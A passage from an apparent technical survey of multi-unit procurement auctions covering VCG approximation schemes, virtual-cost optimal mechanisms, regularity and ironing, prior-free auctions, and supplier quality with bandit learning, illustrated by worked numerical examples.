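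1. **Find a rough answer.** For each choice of a flexible supplier and one of its price ranges, the algorithm commits to the smallest quantity in that range. It then goes through the other offers by unit price and accepts those that fit. If an offer is larger than the quantity still needed, the algorithm records the cost of completing the order with it. It stops if that offer costs no more than everything accepted so far, and otherwise sets the offer aside and continues. If it reaches the flexible supplier's further units and they can complete the order, it buys only as many as it needs and stops. The cheapest completed order costs *V*.
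2. **Round the costs.** The algorithm expresses the cost of each breakpoint in steps of *εV*/*n*, rounding up, where *n* is the number of suppliers and *ε* sets the precision.
3. **Fill in a table.** It again picks a flexible supplier and a price range. For every number of steps, it finds the most units it can get from the other suppliers at their breakpoints.
4. **Complete the order.** For each entry in the last row of the table, it buys the remaining units from the flexible supplier, if they fall within the chosen range, and calculates the total cost without rounding. An entry that needs less than the minimum for that range still has to include the minimum.
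5. **Repeat.** It goes through every flexible supplier and price range and keeps the cheapest result.

If *A*(*i*, *c*) is the most units the buyer can get from the first *i* suppliers for at most *c* steps, the table follows the rule

*A*(*i*, *c*) = max { *A*(*i* − 1, *c*), max<sub>*j*</sub> [*A*(*i* − 1, *c* − *c<sub>ij</sub>*) + *u<sub>ij</sub>*] },

where *u<sub>ij</sub>* is the quantity at supplier *i*'s *j*-th breakpoint and *c<sub>ij</sub>* is its cost in steps. The buyer either skips the supplier or takes one of its breakpoints that it can afford.

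The rough answer costs at most twice the minimum. If the cheapest division includes an offer that the algorithm set aside, that offer costs no more than the minimum. The algorithm set it aside because it cost more than all the offers accepted up to then combined, so completing the order with it costs less than twice the minimum. Otherwise, the accepted offers have the lowest unit prices available and together cost less than the minimum, and the offer that completes the order costs no more than they do.

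In the example with X, Y and Z, the rough answer is already the best division. When the algorithm commits to Y's 50 units, X's lot is larger than the 50 units still needed and costs more than the 500 accepted so far. The algorithm sets it aside and completes the order with Z, for a total of 1,000. With *ε* = 0.15, each step is 50, so X's lot costs 11 steps and the others cost 10 each. The table therefore also leads to Y and Z. With *ε* = 0.6, each step is 200 and all three lots cost three steps. X then offers more units for the same number of steps, so the table leads to a division that includes X and costs 1,040, which is more than the rough answer.

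Rounding adds less than one step per supplier, so the total error is at most *εV*, which is at most 2*ε* times the minimum cost. Using *ε*/2 in place of *ε* reduces this bound to *ε* times the minimum cost. The algorithm fills in a table of about *n* rows and *n*/*ε* columns for each of roughly *n* choices of flexible supplier and range, so the running time grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>/*ε*. For 100 suppliers and an *ε* of 0.01, that is about 100 million operations, multiplied by a constant, regardless of how many units the buyer wants. If each supplier has up to *k* price ranges, *kn* replaces *n* in the formula.

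The VCG payments also depend on what the order would cost without each winner. Kothari and colleagues build one set of tables taking the suppliers from first to last and another taking them from last to first, so they don't have to start again for each winner. To leave out the tenth supplier, the algorithm combines the row for the first nine from one table with the row for everyone after the tenth from the other. Calculating all the payments takes about log *n* times as long as finding the division, provided that removing any one supplier raises the cost by no more than a fixed factor. In the example, removing Y or Z raises it by 4 per cent.

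### How much a supplier can gain

Under the VCG formula, a supplier's profit equals an amount that depends only on the other bids, minus the total cost of the chosen division, counting the supplier's own true cost and the others' stated costs. Let *C* be the lowest possible value of this total. If the supplier bids truthfully, the algorithm finds a division with a total of at most (1 + *ε*)*C*. Lying cannot bring the total below *C*, so it gains the supplier at most *εC*. The unit-price rule chose a division that cost 4 per cent more than the minimum of 1,000, so the limit is 40, which is what X gained by overstating its cost.

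Kothari and colleagues state the limit in terms of surplus, which is the value of the order minus its cost. Let *W* be the greatest possible surplus, and suppose the algorithm always secures at least *W*/(1 + *ε*). The most a supplier can gain by lying is then

*W* − *W*/(1 + *ε*) = *εW*/(1 + *ε*).

If the order is worth 1,100 to the buyer, the best division gives a surplus of 100 and the unit-price rule gives 60. Then *ε* is 2/3 and *ε*/(1 + *ε*) is 0.4, so the limit is again 40. Their proof uses an auction in which the algorithm approximates total value. In procurement the algorithm approximates cost, and the *ε* for cost can be much smaller than the *ε* for surplus, as it is here (0.04 compared with 0.67). A buyer whose order is worth little more than it costs therefore needs a very precise algorithm to keep the possible gain to a small share of the surplus.

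To profit from a lie, a supplier needs to know much about the other bids and find a better division than the buyer did. If only one supplier lies, a profitable lie also lowers the cost of the division, as X's did. Kothari and colleagues give no limit on the damage that several suppliers might do by lying at once. A gain of 1 per cent of the cost of an order can be large compared with one supplier's usual profit.

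A truthful supplier may lose money, as X lost 40. Kothari and colleagues suggest a correction that, in procurement, amounts to never paying a supplier less than it bid. With the unit-price rule, X would then receive 540 for a truthful bid and break even. But it could also bid 599, still come first on the list, and be paid 599, gaining 59 by lying. The buyer has to allow for this possible gain when choosing the precision.

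### Limits on deterministic truthful auctions

If bidders' values for identical units can follow any pattern, the best guarantee anyone has achieved with a fast, deterministic and truthful auction is half of the greatest possible total value. There is some evidence that this is the limit. *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (2015) credits Ron Lavi, Ahuva Mu'alem and Nisan with a proof for two-bidder auctions that always sell every unit. The theorem is about selling, where having to sell every unit is restrictive because a seller could keep some back. The equivalent condition is more natural for a buyer who has to fill an order.

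*Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) reaches the same limit under a different condition, scalability, which means that multiplying every bid by the same number, as a change of currency would, leaves the allocation unchanged. For two units, the only scalable truthful auctions that guarantee more than half belong to a family called triage auctions. Proving this without assuming scalability would establish the limit of one half for every fast, deterministic and truthful auction of many units.

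Researchers have proved larger gaps for artificial variants of the problem. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) describes a variant in which an ordinary algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, but no fast, deterministic and truthful auction can guarantee any fixed fraction of it. In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009), a seller must sell either nothing or every unit, with at least one unit going to each of two bidders. Auctions that are truthful in expectation can come arbitrarily close to the greatest value in this variant, but no fast, universally truthful auction can guarantee more than half of it. Babaioff and colleagues found the first gap for single-crossing bidders, but only by inventing an objective that gives most allocations a score of zero.

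Later work also distinguishes two meanings of truthfulness in auctions with several rounds. Truthful bidding may be best as long as the other bidders behave consistently with some set of values, or it may be best however they behave, even if they react to earlier bids in ways that no values would explain. The difference matters in the clock auction with visible quantities, where a rival can punish a supplier for staying in. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) studies the stricter requirement for identical units with decreasing marginal values, the selling counterpart of rising marginal costs. Under this requirement, finding the exact optimum for two bidders takes communication that grows at least as fast as *m* log *m*, but coming within a small percentage of it takes very little.

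The strongest recent results are for auctions of different items. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) proved the first gap for more than two bidders between what is achievable when bidders are simply honest and what a truthful auction can achieve. For one mix of bidder types, three honest bidders can secure half of the greatest possible value with a modest amount of communication, but no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than 36.6 per cent without an exponential amount. The paper leaves identical units to future work.

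Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, shows that the stricter requirement can greatly worsen the outcome even when the exact optimum is easy to find. For bidders who treat items as substitutes in a particular sense, VCG payments are truthful in the weaker sense and need only modest communication. Deterministic auctions that meet the stricter requirement with modest communication fall further short of the optimum as the number of items grows. For bidders whose values can follow any pattern, Qiu determines the best possible guarantee under the stricter requirement up to a constant factor. For deterministic auctions that are truthful in the weaker sense, nobody has proved any limit beyond those that apply to honest bidders.

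## Minimising the expected payment when cost distributions are known

A VCG auction divides an order among suppliers so that the total production cost is as low as possible. A buyer that cares only about its own spending can often pay less on average by choosing a different division, if it knows how likely each cost is for each supplier.

A supplier's profit depends on how much the buyer would have bought from it if its cost had been higher. If the buyer is willing to buy a unit at a stated cost of 14, it must also pay at least 14 when the supplier's true cost is 11, because otherwise the supplier would state 14. Buying from a supplier at high stated costs therefore raises what the buyer must pay that supplier when its cost is low. By buying less at high stated costs, the buyer gives up some cheap production but reduces these payments.

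### Virtual cost

Suppose a supplier's cost for one unit is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20, and the buyer pays 14 for the unit if the stated cost is 14 or less. Raising both the limit and the payment to 14.01 increases the probability of buying the unit by 0.001, at a price of about 14. The buyer also pays 0.01 more whenever the cost is below 14, which happens 40 per cent of the time. This adds 0.004 to the expected payment, or 4 for every extra unit the buyer expects to get, which brings the cost of each extra unit to 18.

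That figure is the supplier's virtual cost. For a supplier with a unit cost of *c* and a capacity of *q*, it is

*H*(*c*, *q*) = *c* + *F*(*c*|*q*) / *f*(*c*|*q*),

where *F*(*c*|*q*) is the probability that a supplier with capacity *q* has a cost of at most *c*, and *f*(*c*|*q*) is the probability density at *c*. If all costs above some minimum are equally likely, up to a maximum, the virtual cost is twice the cost minus the minimum.

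Gujar and Narahari derive the formula from the conditions for truthful bidding with private capacity. *X*(*c*, *q*) is again the number of units the supplier expects to sell.

1. The expected payment is the production cost, *c* · *X*(*c*, *q*), plus the supplier's profit, which is its profit at the highest possible cost plus the integral of *X*(*t*, *q*) from *c* up to that cost.
2. The buyer sets the profit at the highest cost to zero, which is the least the supplier will accept.
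3. The buyer averages the integral over all the costs the supplier might have. Sales at a cost of *t* add to the supplier's profit whenever its true cost is below *t*, so they count with a weight of *F*(*t*|*q*). The average profit is therefore ∫ *X*(*t*, *q*) *F*(*t*|*q*) d*t*.
4. Dividing and multiplying by the density turns this into an average of *X* · *F*/*f*. Adding the production cost gives an average payment equal to the average of *H*(*c*, *q*) · *X*(*c*, *q*).

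The buyer's expected total payment is thus the expected virtual cost of everything it buys. To minimise it, the buyer chooses the division with the lowest total virtual cost for each set of bids. When each supplier has a constant unit cost, the buyer fills the order from the lowest virtual cost upwards and pays by the integral formula.

### An order for 600 units

A buyer wants 600 units from two suppliers that can each deliver 500. Within each supplier's range, every cost is equally likely.

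| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible costs | 10 to 20 | 6 to 20 |
| Stated cost | 14 | 13 |
| Virtual cost | 18 | 20 |
| Units sold | 500 | 100 |
| Payment | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Production cost | 7,000 | 1,300 |
| Profit | 1,000 | 700 |

Supplier 1 has the higher cost but the lower virtual cost, so it sells all 500 units it can make. It would still do so at any stated cost below 15, where its virtual cost reaches supplier 2's virtual cost of 20. At stated costs from 15 to 20, it would sell only the 100 units that supplier 2 cannot make. The integral formula gives 14 × 500 for the stated cost, plus 500 × 1 for the costs from 14 to 15 and 100 × 5 for those from 15 to 20. The total is 8,000, the same as paying 15 each for 400 units and 20 each for 100.

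Supplier 2 would sell 100 units at any stated cost from 12 to 20. It receives 13 × 100 + 100 × 7 = 2,000, or 20 per unit.

The cheapest division would take 500 units from supplier 2 and 100 from supplier 1, and would cost 7,900 to produce instead of 8,300. With a reserve price of 20, VCG payments for it would total 9,600. The auction designed to minimise expected payments therefore costs the buyer 400 more with these bids, although it costs less on average. Each supplier is certain to sell 100 units at 20, and the two compete for the other 400. Ranking by virtual cost gives supplier 1 an advantage of 2 per unit in that competition. If supplier 2's cost were 11, it would win the 400 units and receive 12 for each, whereas VCG would pay it 14. Supplier 2 wins them half the time, and the buyer then saves 2 per unit. Otherwise, the buyer pays supplier 1 up to 2 more per unit than under VCG. The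 average total payment is 10,362, compared with 10,476 under VCG, a saving of about 1 per cent.

Supplier 2 is at a disadvantage because its cost could have been as low as 6, so it has more room to overstate. If both suppliers' costs came from the same distribution and virtual cost rose with cost, the rankings by cost and by virtual cost would agree. With constant unit costs, the cheapest division would then also minimise the expected payment for a fixed order. A buyer that must treat all suppliers alike cannot handicap one of them in this way.

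The buyer can run the same auction as a descending clock with a separate price for each supplier. Supplier 2's price falls first, from 20 to 18, and then both prices fall together, staying 2 apart. Supplier 2 gives up the 400 contested units when its price reaches 13 and the other supplier's reaches 15. *Optimal Descending Mechanisms for Constrained Procurement* shows that descending auctions can minimise the expected payment even when groups of suppliers share a capacity limit or the buyer has to follow certain business rules. *Procurement auctions with capacity constrained suppliers* also finds a descending clock optimal for the buyer.

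### Refusing units that are worth their cost

So far the buyer has had to fill the whole order. If it can use a partial order and values each unit at 24, it should refuse any unit with a virtual cost above 24. This sets a reserve price of 17 for supplier 1 and 15 for supplier 2. With the bids in the table, the payments fall to 7,700 and 1,500, a total of 9,200. But if supplier 1's cost were 18, the buyer would buy nothing from that supplier, even though each unit would be worth 6 more to the buyer than it cost to make.

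The take-it-or-leave-it offer of 10 discussed at the beginning follows the same logic. The virtual cost there is twice the cost, so it equals the outside source's price of 20 when the cost is 10. In the 600-unit case, never refusing is best only if the buyer values each unit at 34 or more, which is supplier 2's highest possible virtual cost.

### Regularity

Ranking suppliers by virtual cost keeps bids truthful if virtual cost never falls as cost rises and never rises as capacity rises. Economists call this condition regularity. The cost requirement ensures that a supplier who states a lower cost never moves down the list and so never sells less, which makes the allocation monotone.

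Under threshold payments, a supplier gains nothing by hiding units if declaring more capacity never raises its virtual cost. When it declares more, it keeps its place on the list or moves up, and its limit is higher, so it sells at least as much at every stated cost. In the example, supplier 1 earns 1,000 by declaring 500 units. If it declared 450, it would lose a profit of 1 on each of the 50 hidden units, and the prices of its other units would stay the same.

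This part of the condition holds when cost and capacity are unrelated. It can fail when large suppliers tend to have lower costs, perhaps because bigger plants are more efficient. Suppose the buyer believes supplier 1's cost lies between 6 and 20 if it can make 500 units, but between 10 and 20 if it can make only 400. If its cost is 14 and it honestly declares 500, its virtual cost is 22, and it sells 100 units for 2,000, earning 600. If it declares 400 instead, its virtual cost drops to 18, and it sells all 400 for 6,500, earning 900.

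The part about cost can fail when costs cluster. Suppliers might, for example, have a cost between 10 and 14 with probability 20 per cent and between 14 and 18 with probability 80 per cent, spread evenly within each range. A supplier's virtual cost then rises to 18 as its cost approaches 14, drops to 15 just above 14, and rises again. Against a rival with a virtual cost of 16.5, the supplier would lose with a cost of 13.5 and win with a cost of 14.2, so at 13.5 it would overstate its cost.

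The remedy is called ironing, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1981 for a seller with one item. The buyer replaces the virtual costs across the troublesome range with their average, weighted by how likely each cost is. Here, every cost from 13 to 14.5 gets a virtual cost of 16. The unironed virtual cost is also 16 at both ends of that range, so the new schedule never falls. The supplier can no longer gain by raising its reported cost from 13.5 to 14.2, because the buyer treats the two costs alike.

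Bhat and colleagues note that ironing also works when capacity is private, provided that cost and capacity are independent. If they are related, a buyer can use a single increasing schedule of virtual costs that ignores capacity. Suppliers still bid truthfully, because declaring more units cannot lower their rank, but the expected payment may no longer be the lowest possible.

### How the theory grew from one winner to several

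Myerson's solution covered a single item. Dasgupta and Spulber (1987), in *Procurement Auctions*, extended the approach to a buyer that also chooses how much to buy. Each supplier in their model has one private number that determines its whole cost schedule, and the buyer values each further unit less. They show that the buyer does better by letting the quantity depend on the winner's cost than by fixing it in advance, because a fixed quantity makes no use of what the winning bid reveals. Under the best rule, the buyer purchases units until the value of the last one equals its virtual marginal cost. This is less than the efficient amount unless the winner has the lowest possible cost. In one numerical example with unit costs between 1 and 2, a winner with the highest cost makes a third of the efficient quantity. The advantage of a variable quantity disappears as the number of suppliers becomes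 very large.

When several suppliers share an order and their marginal costs rise with quantity, production cost is lowest if every supplier has the same marginal cost, but the buyer's expected payment is lowest if they have the same virtual marginal cost. Suppose that a supplier's *q*-th unit costs *θq* cents, where *θ* is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A buyer needs a total of 300 units from two suppliers, one with a *θ* of 1 and the other with a *θ* of 1.5.

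| | First supplier (*θ* = 1) | Second supplier (*θ* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual *θ* | 1 | 2 |
| Units in the cheapest division | 180 | 120 |
| Units in the payment-minimising division | 200 | 100 |
| Cost of the last unit, payment-minimising division | 200 cents | 150 cents |

The buyer moves 20 units to the more efficient supplier even though the two suppliers' costs come from the same distribution. Buying less from suppliers with a high *θ* reduces the profit that the buyer must leave to those with a low *θ*. *Managing Procurement Auctions* (Dasgupta and Spulber, 1989) gives the analysis for both single and multiple suppliers.

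The buyer implements the single-winner rule by announcing a payment for every quantity and buying from the supplier that offers the largest quantity. Choosing the lowest unit price does not work in general, because a supplier with lower costs sells more units and may need a higher price per unit if its marginal costs rise with quantity.

Chen (2007), in *Auctioning Supply Contracts*, found a more convenient procedure for suppliers with constant unit costs and unlimited capacity. The buyer again announces a payment for every quantity, but suppliers bid a lump-sum fee for the contract, and the winner then chooses how much to deliver. For example, suppose the *Q*-th unit is worth 40 − *Q*/10 to the buyer, and unit costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 20. The best contract pays 25 − *Q*/20 for the *Q*-th unit. A supplier with a unit cost of 14 would deliver 220 units, receive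 4,290 and make 1,210 before the fee. A supplier with a unit cost of 16 would make 810 before the fee. If these two compete in an open auction, the first wins with a fee of 810 and keeps 400. The buyer pays 3,480 net for the 220 units. The efficient quantity would be 260.

The same contract is optimal for any number of suppliers, because more competition changes only the lump-sum fee. It also works with open, second-price or first-price bidding. Dasgupta and Spulber's schedule depends on the number of suppliers, and Chen shows that it stops being optimal if the buyer switches to an open ascending or second-price auction. He compares the fee to the slotting allowances that manufacturers pay shops to stock their products.

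A supplier with unlimited capacity can always fill the order alone. *Optimal procurement mechanisms for divisible goods with capacitated suppliers* (Iyengar and Kumar, 2008) treats each supplier's unit cost and capacity as private information, and the buyer may have to divide the order. The regularity condition in both cost and capacity comes from this paper.

Malakhov and Vohra (2004), in *Single and Multi-Dimensional Optimal Auctions*, reach a similar rule for a finite list of possible costs and capacities. They model an auction for a seller but assume, with procurement in mind, that nobody overstates capacity. With three equally likely costs of 10, 12 and 14, the procurement version gives virtual costs of 10, 14 and 18. The best payments again follow from shortest paths through a graph of possible reports. The right path is usually hard to identify when each bidder has two private numbers,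 but if nobody overstates capacity, it runs through the possible capacities first and then through the costs at the bidder's own capacity. A finite list also makes ironing easier, because a buyer can do it with a linear programme. They later published the work on capacities as *An optimal auction for capacity constrained bidders* (2009).

### Volume discounts and fixed bundles

Virtual costs extend easily to volume discounts if one private number determines the whole schedule. Suppose a supplier's unit cost is 10 per cent lower on orders of more than 100 units, and the buyer knows this discount but not the basic cost. If the basic cost is 14 and was equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20, the buyer treats the supplier as offering units at 18, or at 16.20 on large orders. The buyer then looks for the division of the order with the lowest total virtual cost, which is the same hard problem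 as before with different numbers.

Minimising the expected payment is much harder when a supplier's schedule contains several private numbers. Malakhov and Vohra observe that most explicit solutions for such bidders depend on some feature that reduces the problem to one dimension or rules out many of the possible lies. Gautam, Hemachandra and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal Auctions for Multi-Unit Procurement with Volume Discount Bids*, first designed a mechanism for bids that state a unit price and a maximum quantity. Their mechanism for discount bids, called VD-OPT in their 2009 paper of the same title, minimises the buyer's expected cost but secures only Bayesian truthfulness and the looser version of individual rationality.

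Gujar and Narahari extend the theory to suppliers that each offer one fixed bundle of different items. In their example, a buyer needs 250 units of item B and 100 units each of A, C and D. The lowest possible costs below are additional assumptions, and every cost from the lowest up to some maximum is assumed to be equally likely.

| Bundle | Capacity | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Virtual cost | Cheapest division | Payment-minimising division |
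|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 110 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| B, C and D | 150 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| A, B, C and D | 120 | 110 | 80 | 140 | 50 | 0 |

The cheapest division costs 19,000 to produce and includes 50 of the complete bundles, while the division that minimises the expected payment costs 19,500 and includes none, because the supplier of that bundle has the most room to overstate its cost. Each supplier still has one private cost and one private capacity, so under the same regularity condition truthful bidding is best whatever the others bid.

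Gujar and Narahari also treat suppliers that can provide either of two bundles but not both. They choose the purchases with the lowest virtual cost, calculated separately for each bundle, and leave the case without regularity unsolved. Even with regularity, this rule can conflict with truthfulness. A truthful mechanism must offer the supplier a price for each bundle that does not depend on its bid, so an equal rise in both costs should never change which bundle the supplier prefers to sell. Under the virtual-cost rule, such a rise can change which bundle the buyer chooses unless the two virtual costs rise at the same rate, as they do when all costs in each range are equally likely.

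### What full truthfulness costs the buyer

When each supplier has a constant unit cost and regularity holds, requiring full truthfulness does not raise the buyer's expected payment, because the auction that minimises this payment is already fully truthful. With more complicated costs, the buyer may expect to pay less by requiring only Bayesian truthfulness.

Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, discuss an example from Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues in which a seller must sell two identical units to two bidders. Each bidder's values for a first and second unit are equally likely to be 1 and 1, 2 and 1, or 5 and 3. The best Bayesian truthful auction raises 191/45 on average, or about 4.24, and the best fully truthful one raises 38/9, or about 4.22. The difference is only half a per cent, but it shows that the two conditions can allow different revenue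 when bidders want several units, although they allow the same revenue for a single unit.

Häfner and colleagues prove that the difference disappears if each bidder's possible sets of values can be ranked so that no unit's value or virtual value falls from one set to the next. In the example, the values meet this condition but the virtual values do not, because the second unit's virtual value goes from 1 to −1 and then to 3.

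Because Bayesian truthfulness can fail when bids leak, Häfner and colleagues look for auctions in which leaked bids do not change anyone's behaviour. In the example, such an auction raises the full 191/45. The seller publicly asks the first bidder, then the second, whether it has the highest values, and then does the same for the middle values. As only one bidder acts at a time, there are no simultaneous bids to leak. The result can fail with a fourth possible set of values, a third bidder or a third unit.

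When the buyer has a budget, requiring full truthfulness can reduce what it can achieve, even if suppliers have constant unit costs. In *Budget-Constrained Procurement*, Belloni, Lopomo and colleagues (2018) study a buyer that wants up to a certain number of units from suppliers whose costs come from the same distribution. The requirement reduces what this buyer can achieve whenever the budget per unit is strictly between the lowest and highest possible costs, but not otherwise. For 600 units with costs between 10 and 20, this affects budgets between 6,000 and 12,000. Belloni and colleagues find the best fully truthful mechanism for two suppliers, which the buyer can run as a descending clock auction, but the best one for three or more is still unknown.

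## Buying without known cost distributions or known quality

The auction with the lowest expected payment ranks suppliers by virtual cost, which a buyer can calculate only if it knows the distribution of suppliers' costs. A buyer could estimate the distribution from past bids, but suppliers who expect this have a reason to inflate those bids, and a new product has no past bids. Prior-free auctions use only the bids in the current auction. Their designers judge them by the worst case, because they can't calculate an average without a distribution.

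### A buyer who resells the units

*Profit Maximizing Prior-free Multi-unit Procurement Auctions with Capacitated Sellers* considers a buyer who resells what it buys and can choose the quantity. Suppose four suppliers have one unit each, at costs of 8, 10, 12 and 16, and every unit resells for 20. A buyer who knew these costs and paid each supplier exactly its cost would make a profit of 34. If it had to pay everyone the same price, its highest profit would be 24, from buying three units at 12. With *n* suppliers, the first of these benchmarks is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times the second, or about 5.2 times for 100 suppliers.

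No truthful auction can guarantee a fixed fraction of either benchmark, because all the profit may come from one low-cost supplier. Suppose there are two suppliers, and one has a cost of 20, which leaves the buyer no profit. The price the buyer offers the other supplier cannot depend on that supplier's own bid, so the buyer has nothing useful to base it on. If the buyer offers 15 and the supplier's cost is 16, the buyer makes nothing, although a buyer who knew the cost would make 4. Choosing the price at random does not help. To guarantee a tenth of the benchmark, the buyer would have to make an offer between the supplier's cost and 20 at least a tenth of the time, however close to 20 the cost was, and no probability distribution can do that.

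The paper therefore uses a weaker benchmark, the best single-price profit from buying at least two units. In the example with four suppliers it is still 24, but with costs of 1 and 19 it falls from 19 to 2. The profit extracting procurement auction (PEPA) makes at least a quarter of this benchmark on average:

1. The buyer flips a coin for each supplier to divide them into two groups.
2. It calculates the best single-price profit for each group.
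3. In each group, it tries to make the profit it calculated for the other. To make a profit of *P*, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th lowest bid is at most (*R*(*k*) − *P*)/*k*, where *R*(*k*) is the revenue from *k* units, and offers those *k* suppliers that price.
4. It buys only from the group that gives it the higher profit.

Suppose the coin puts the suppliers with costs of 8 and 16 in one group and those with costs of 10 and 12 in the other. The best profit is 12 from the first group and 16 from the second. To make 16 from the first group, the buyer could pay at most 12 each for two units or 4 for one, and the suppliers' costs are too high for either. It can make 12 from the second group by buying both units at 14 each, which gives it half the benchmark.

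The guarantee is lowest, at 25 per cent of the benchmark, when the benchmark involves buying from two or three suppliers. If there are two, the coin puts them in the same group half the time, and the buyer may then make nothing. Otherwise the buyer makes at least half the benchmark. The guarantee rises to 38 per cent with ten suppliers and 46 per cent with 100.

PEPA is truthful if every unit resells for the same price. The paper claims more broadly that it is truthful whenever each further unit adds no more revenue than the one before, but this is not always correct. Suppose one unit brings in 20 and two bring in 24, the target profit is 10, and the suppliers in a group have costs of 7.50 and 8. To reach its target, the buyer can pay at most 7 each for two units, so it buys one from the cheaper supplier for 10. The other supplier could bid 7, win instead and earn 2. The buyer can prevent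 this by paying each winner the threshold payment, which is the lower of the offered price and the first rejected bid.

If suppliers have several units each and the buyer knows their capacities, the same procedure works with units in place of suppliers. The guarantee is still a quarter if all capacities are equal. Otherwise it is a quarter times the ratio of the smallest capacity to the largest, because the coin may put the large suppliers together. If capacities range from 100 to 500 units, the guarantee is 5 per cent.

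When capacities are private, the auction remains truthful if every unit resells for the same price. The buyer then pays the resale price minus *P*/*k* per unit, so a supplier that hides units lowers its own price as well as its sales. If later units resell for less, a supplier can earn more by hiding capacity. Suppose the first 200 units resell for 15 each and any further units for 2 each, the target *P* is 600, and two suppliers can each provide 120 units at a cost of 8 per unit. The buyer takes all 240 units at 10.33 each, and each supplier earns 280. If one supplier declares only 80 units, the buyer takes 200 units at 12 each and that supplier earns 320. The paper leaves open how to design a truthful auction with a similar guarantee for this case, and for suppliers that offer volume discounts.

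### Paying a constant share of the buyer's value

If a supplier has only one unit to sell, an offer that is slightly too low can lose the buyer the whole purchase. When the supplier can choose any quantity, a low offer loses the buyer only some of the units, so a stronger guarantee is possible. In *Procurement without Priors*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) propose that the buyer pay a fixed share of the value of whatever quantity the supplier chooses to deliver.

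Suppose *q* units are worth 20√*q* to the buyer, and the buyer offers to pay half of that. A supplier with a unit cost of 1 earns the most by delivering 25 units, which are worth 100, so the buyer pays 50 and keeps 50. The efficient quantity is 100 units, worth 200 and costing 100, so the buyer gets half of the greatest possible surplus of 100. If the unit cost is 0.50, the supplier delivers 100 units, and the buyer keeps 100 out of a possible surplus of 200. The buyer gets half of the greatest possible surplus at any constant unit cost.

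More generally, suppose the value of *q* units is proportional to *q<sup>σ</sup>*, where *σ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the value of further units falls more slowly. The best share to pay is then *σ*, and the buyer gets at least a fraction *σ*<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup> of the greatest possible surplus. This fraction is never less than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, and no other payment schedule guarantees more. If the share fell as the quantity rose, for instance, then at some unit cost the supplier would supply fewer units than under a constant share.

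The guarantee is weaker if the supplier's marginal cost can rise in any pattern. In the worst case, the first units cost the supplier nothing and the buyer pays for them anyway. With *σ* = 1/2, the buyer should offer about 41 per cent of the value, which guarantees it about the same share of the greatest surplus. The guarantee is roughly 1 − *σ*, so it becomes very weak when further units are worth almost as much as the first. Choosing the offered share at random hardly improves it.

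The model has only one supplier, but the guarantee carries over to several if the buyer runs a VCG auction as if the order were worth only the share of its value that the buyer is willing to pay. This auction buys the same total quantity as the buyer would get from one supplier with their combined production costs. Let *Q* be that total and *V* the reduced value of the whole order. A supplier that sells *q<sub>i</sub>* units receives at most the value those units add, since the buyer could do without them. Because each further unit is worth less than the one before, this added value is at most a fraction *q<sub>i</sub>*/*Q* of *V*. The payments therefore add up to no more than *V*.

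Competition can leave the buyer much better off than the guarantee. If a second supplier with a unit cost of 1.25 competes with the one whose unit cost is 1, the cheaper supplier still delivers 25 units but receives 30 instead of 50. None of this helps a buyer who needs an exact quantity, because that purchase is again all or nothing.

A buyer who pays winners their own bids still needs information about costs. *At What Cost?* (2026) shows that suppliers' bids in such an auction can become almost identical, so that each supplier is about equally likely to win regardless of its cost. The ratio of the expected cost to the minimum cost then has no upper limit. If the buyer knows only the range of possible costs, one remedy is to keep an outside source available at the highest possible cost and enter a random bid on its behalf.

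### Suppliers of different quality

In the hospital example from Bhat and colleagues, the buyer knows the distribution of manufacturers' costs but not the quality of each one's drug, which it can learn only by buying some. Each supplier has a private unit cost, a private capacity and a fixed quality between 0 and 1. On average, a unit is worth *R* times the supplier's quality to the buyer.

If the buyer knows the qualities, it can use an auction that Bhat and colleagues call 2D-OPT. The buyer scores each supplier by the average value of its units minus its virtual cost, then buys from the highest-scoring suppliers first, stopping if the scores become negative. Suppose the buyer wants up to 600 units, *R* is 40, each supplier can provide 500 units, and every cost from 10 to 20 is equally likely.

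| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average value of a unit | 36 | 28 |
| Stated cost | 16 | 13 |
| Virtual cost | 22 | 16 |
| Score | 14 | 12 |
| Units sold | 500 | 100 |
| Payment | 8,800 | 1,900 |

Supplier 1 has higher costs but sells more because its units are better. Supplier 2 could supply 400 of those units instead, and would if supplier 1 stated a cost above 17, so the buyer pays 17 for each of the 400. The buyer pays 20, the highest possible cost, for each of the 100 units that no other supplier can make. Supplier 2 receives 19 per unit, the stated cost at which its score would reach zero. Under the regularity condition on virtual costs, 2D-OPT is fully truthful about cost and capacity, and no Bayesian truthful and individually rational auction gives the buyer a higher expected profit. The algorithm printed in the 2015 paper has "max" where it needs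 "min" in the lines that set quantities and cap payments.

### Why learning gives suppliers a reason to lie

A buyer that does not know the suppliers' quality faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it must choose repeatedly among options and sees only the results of those it picks. A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The buyer scores each supplier by its average quality so far plus a bonus, which is large for suppliers the buyer has rarely tried, and buys from the one with the best score. The bonus prevents a few bad results from permanently ruling out a good supplier.

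Calculating threshold payments one unit at a time does not make truthful bidding best under this rule. Suppose the buyer wants 100 units, one after another, and scores suppliers by estimated value minus stated cost. It has long experience with supplier A, whose units are worth 30 and cost 14 to make. It has never tried supplier B, which bids 10, but optimistically values B's units at 25. If A bids truthfully, its score is 16 and B's is 15. A sells all 100 units at 15, the highest bid that would still have won, and earns a total profit of 100.

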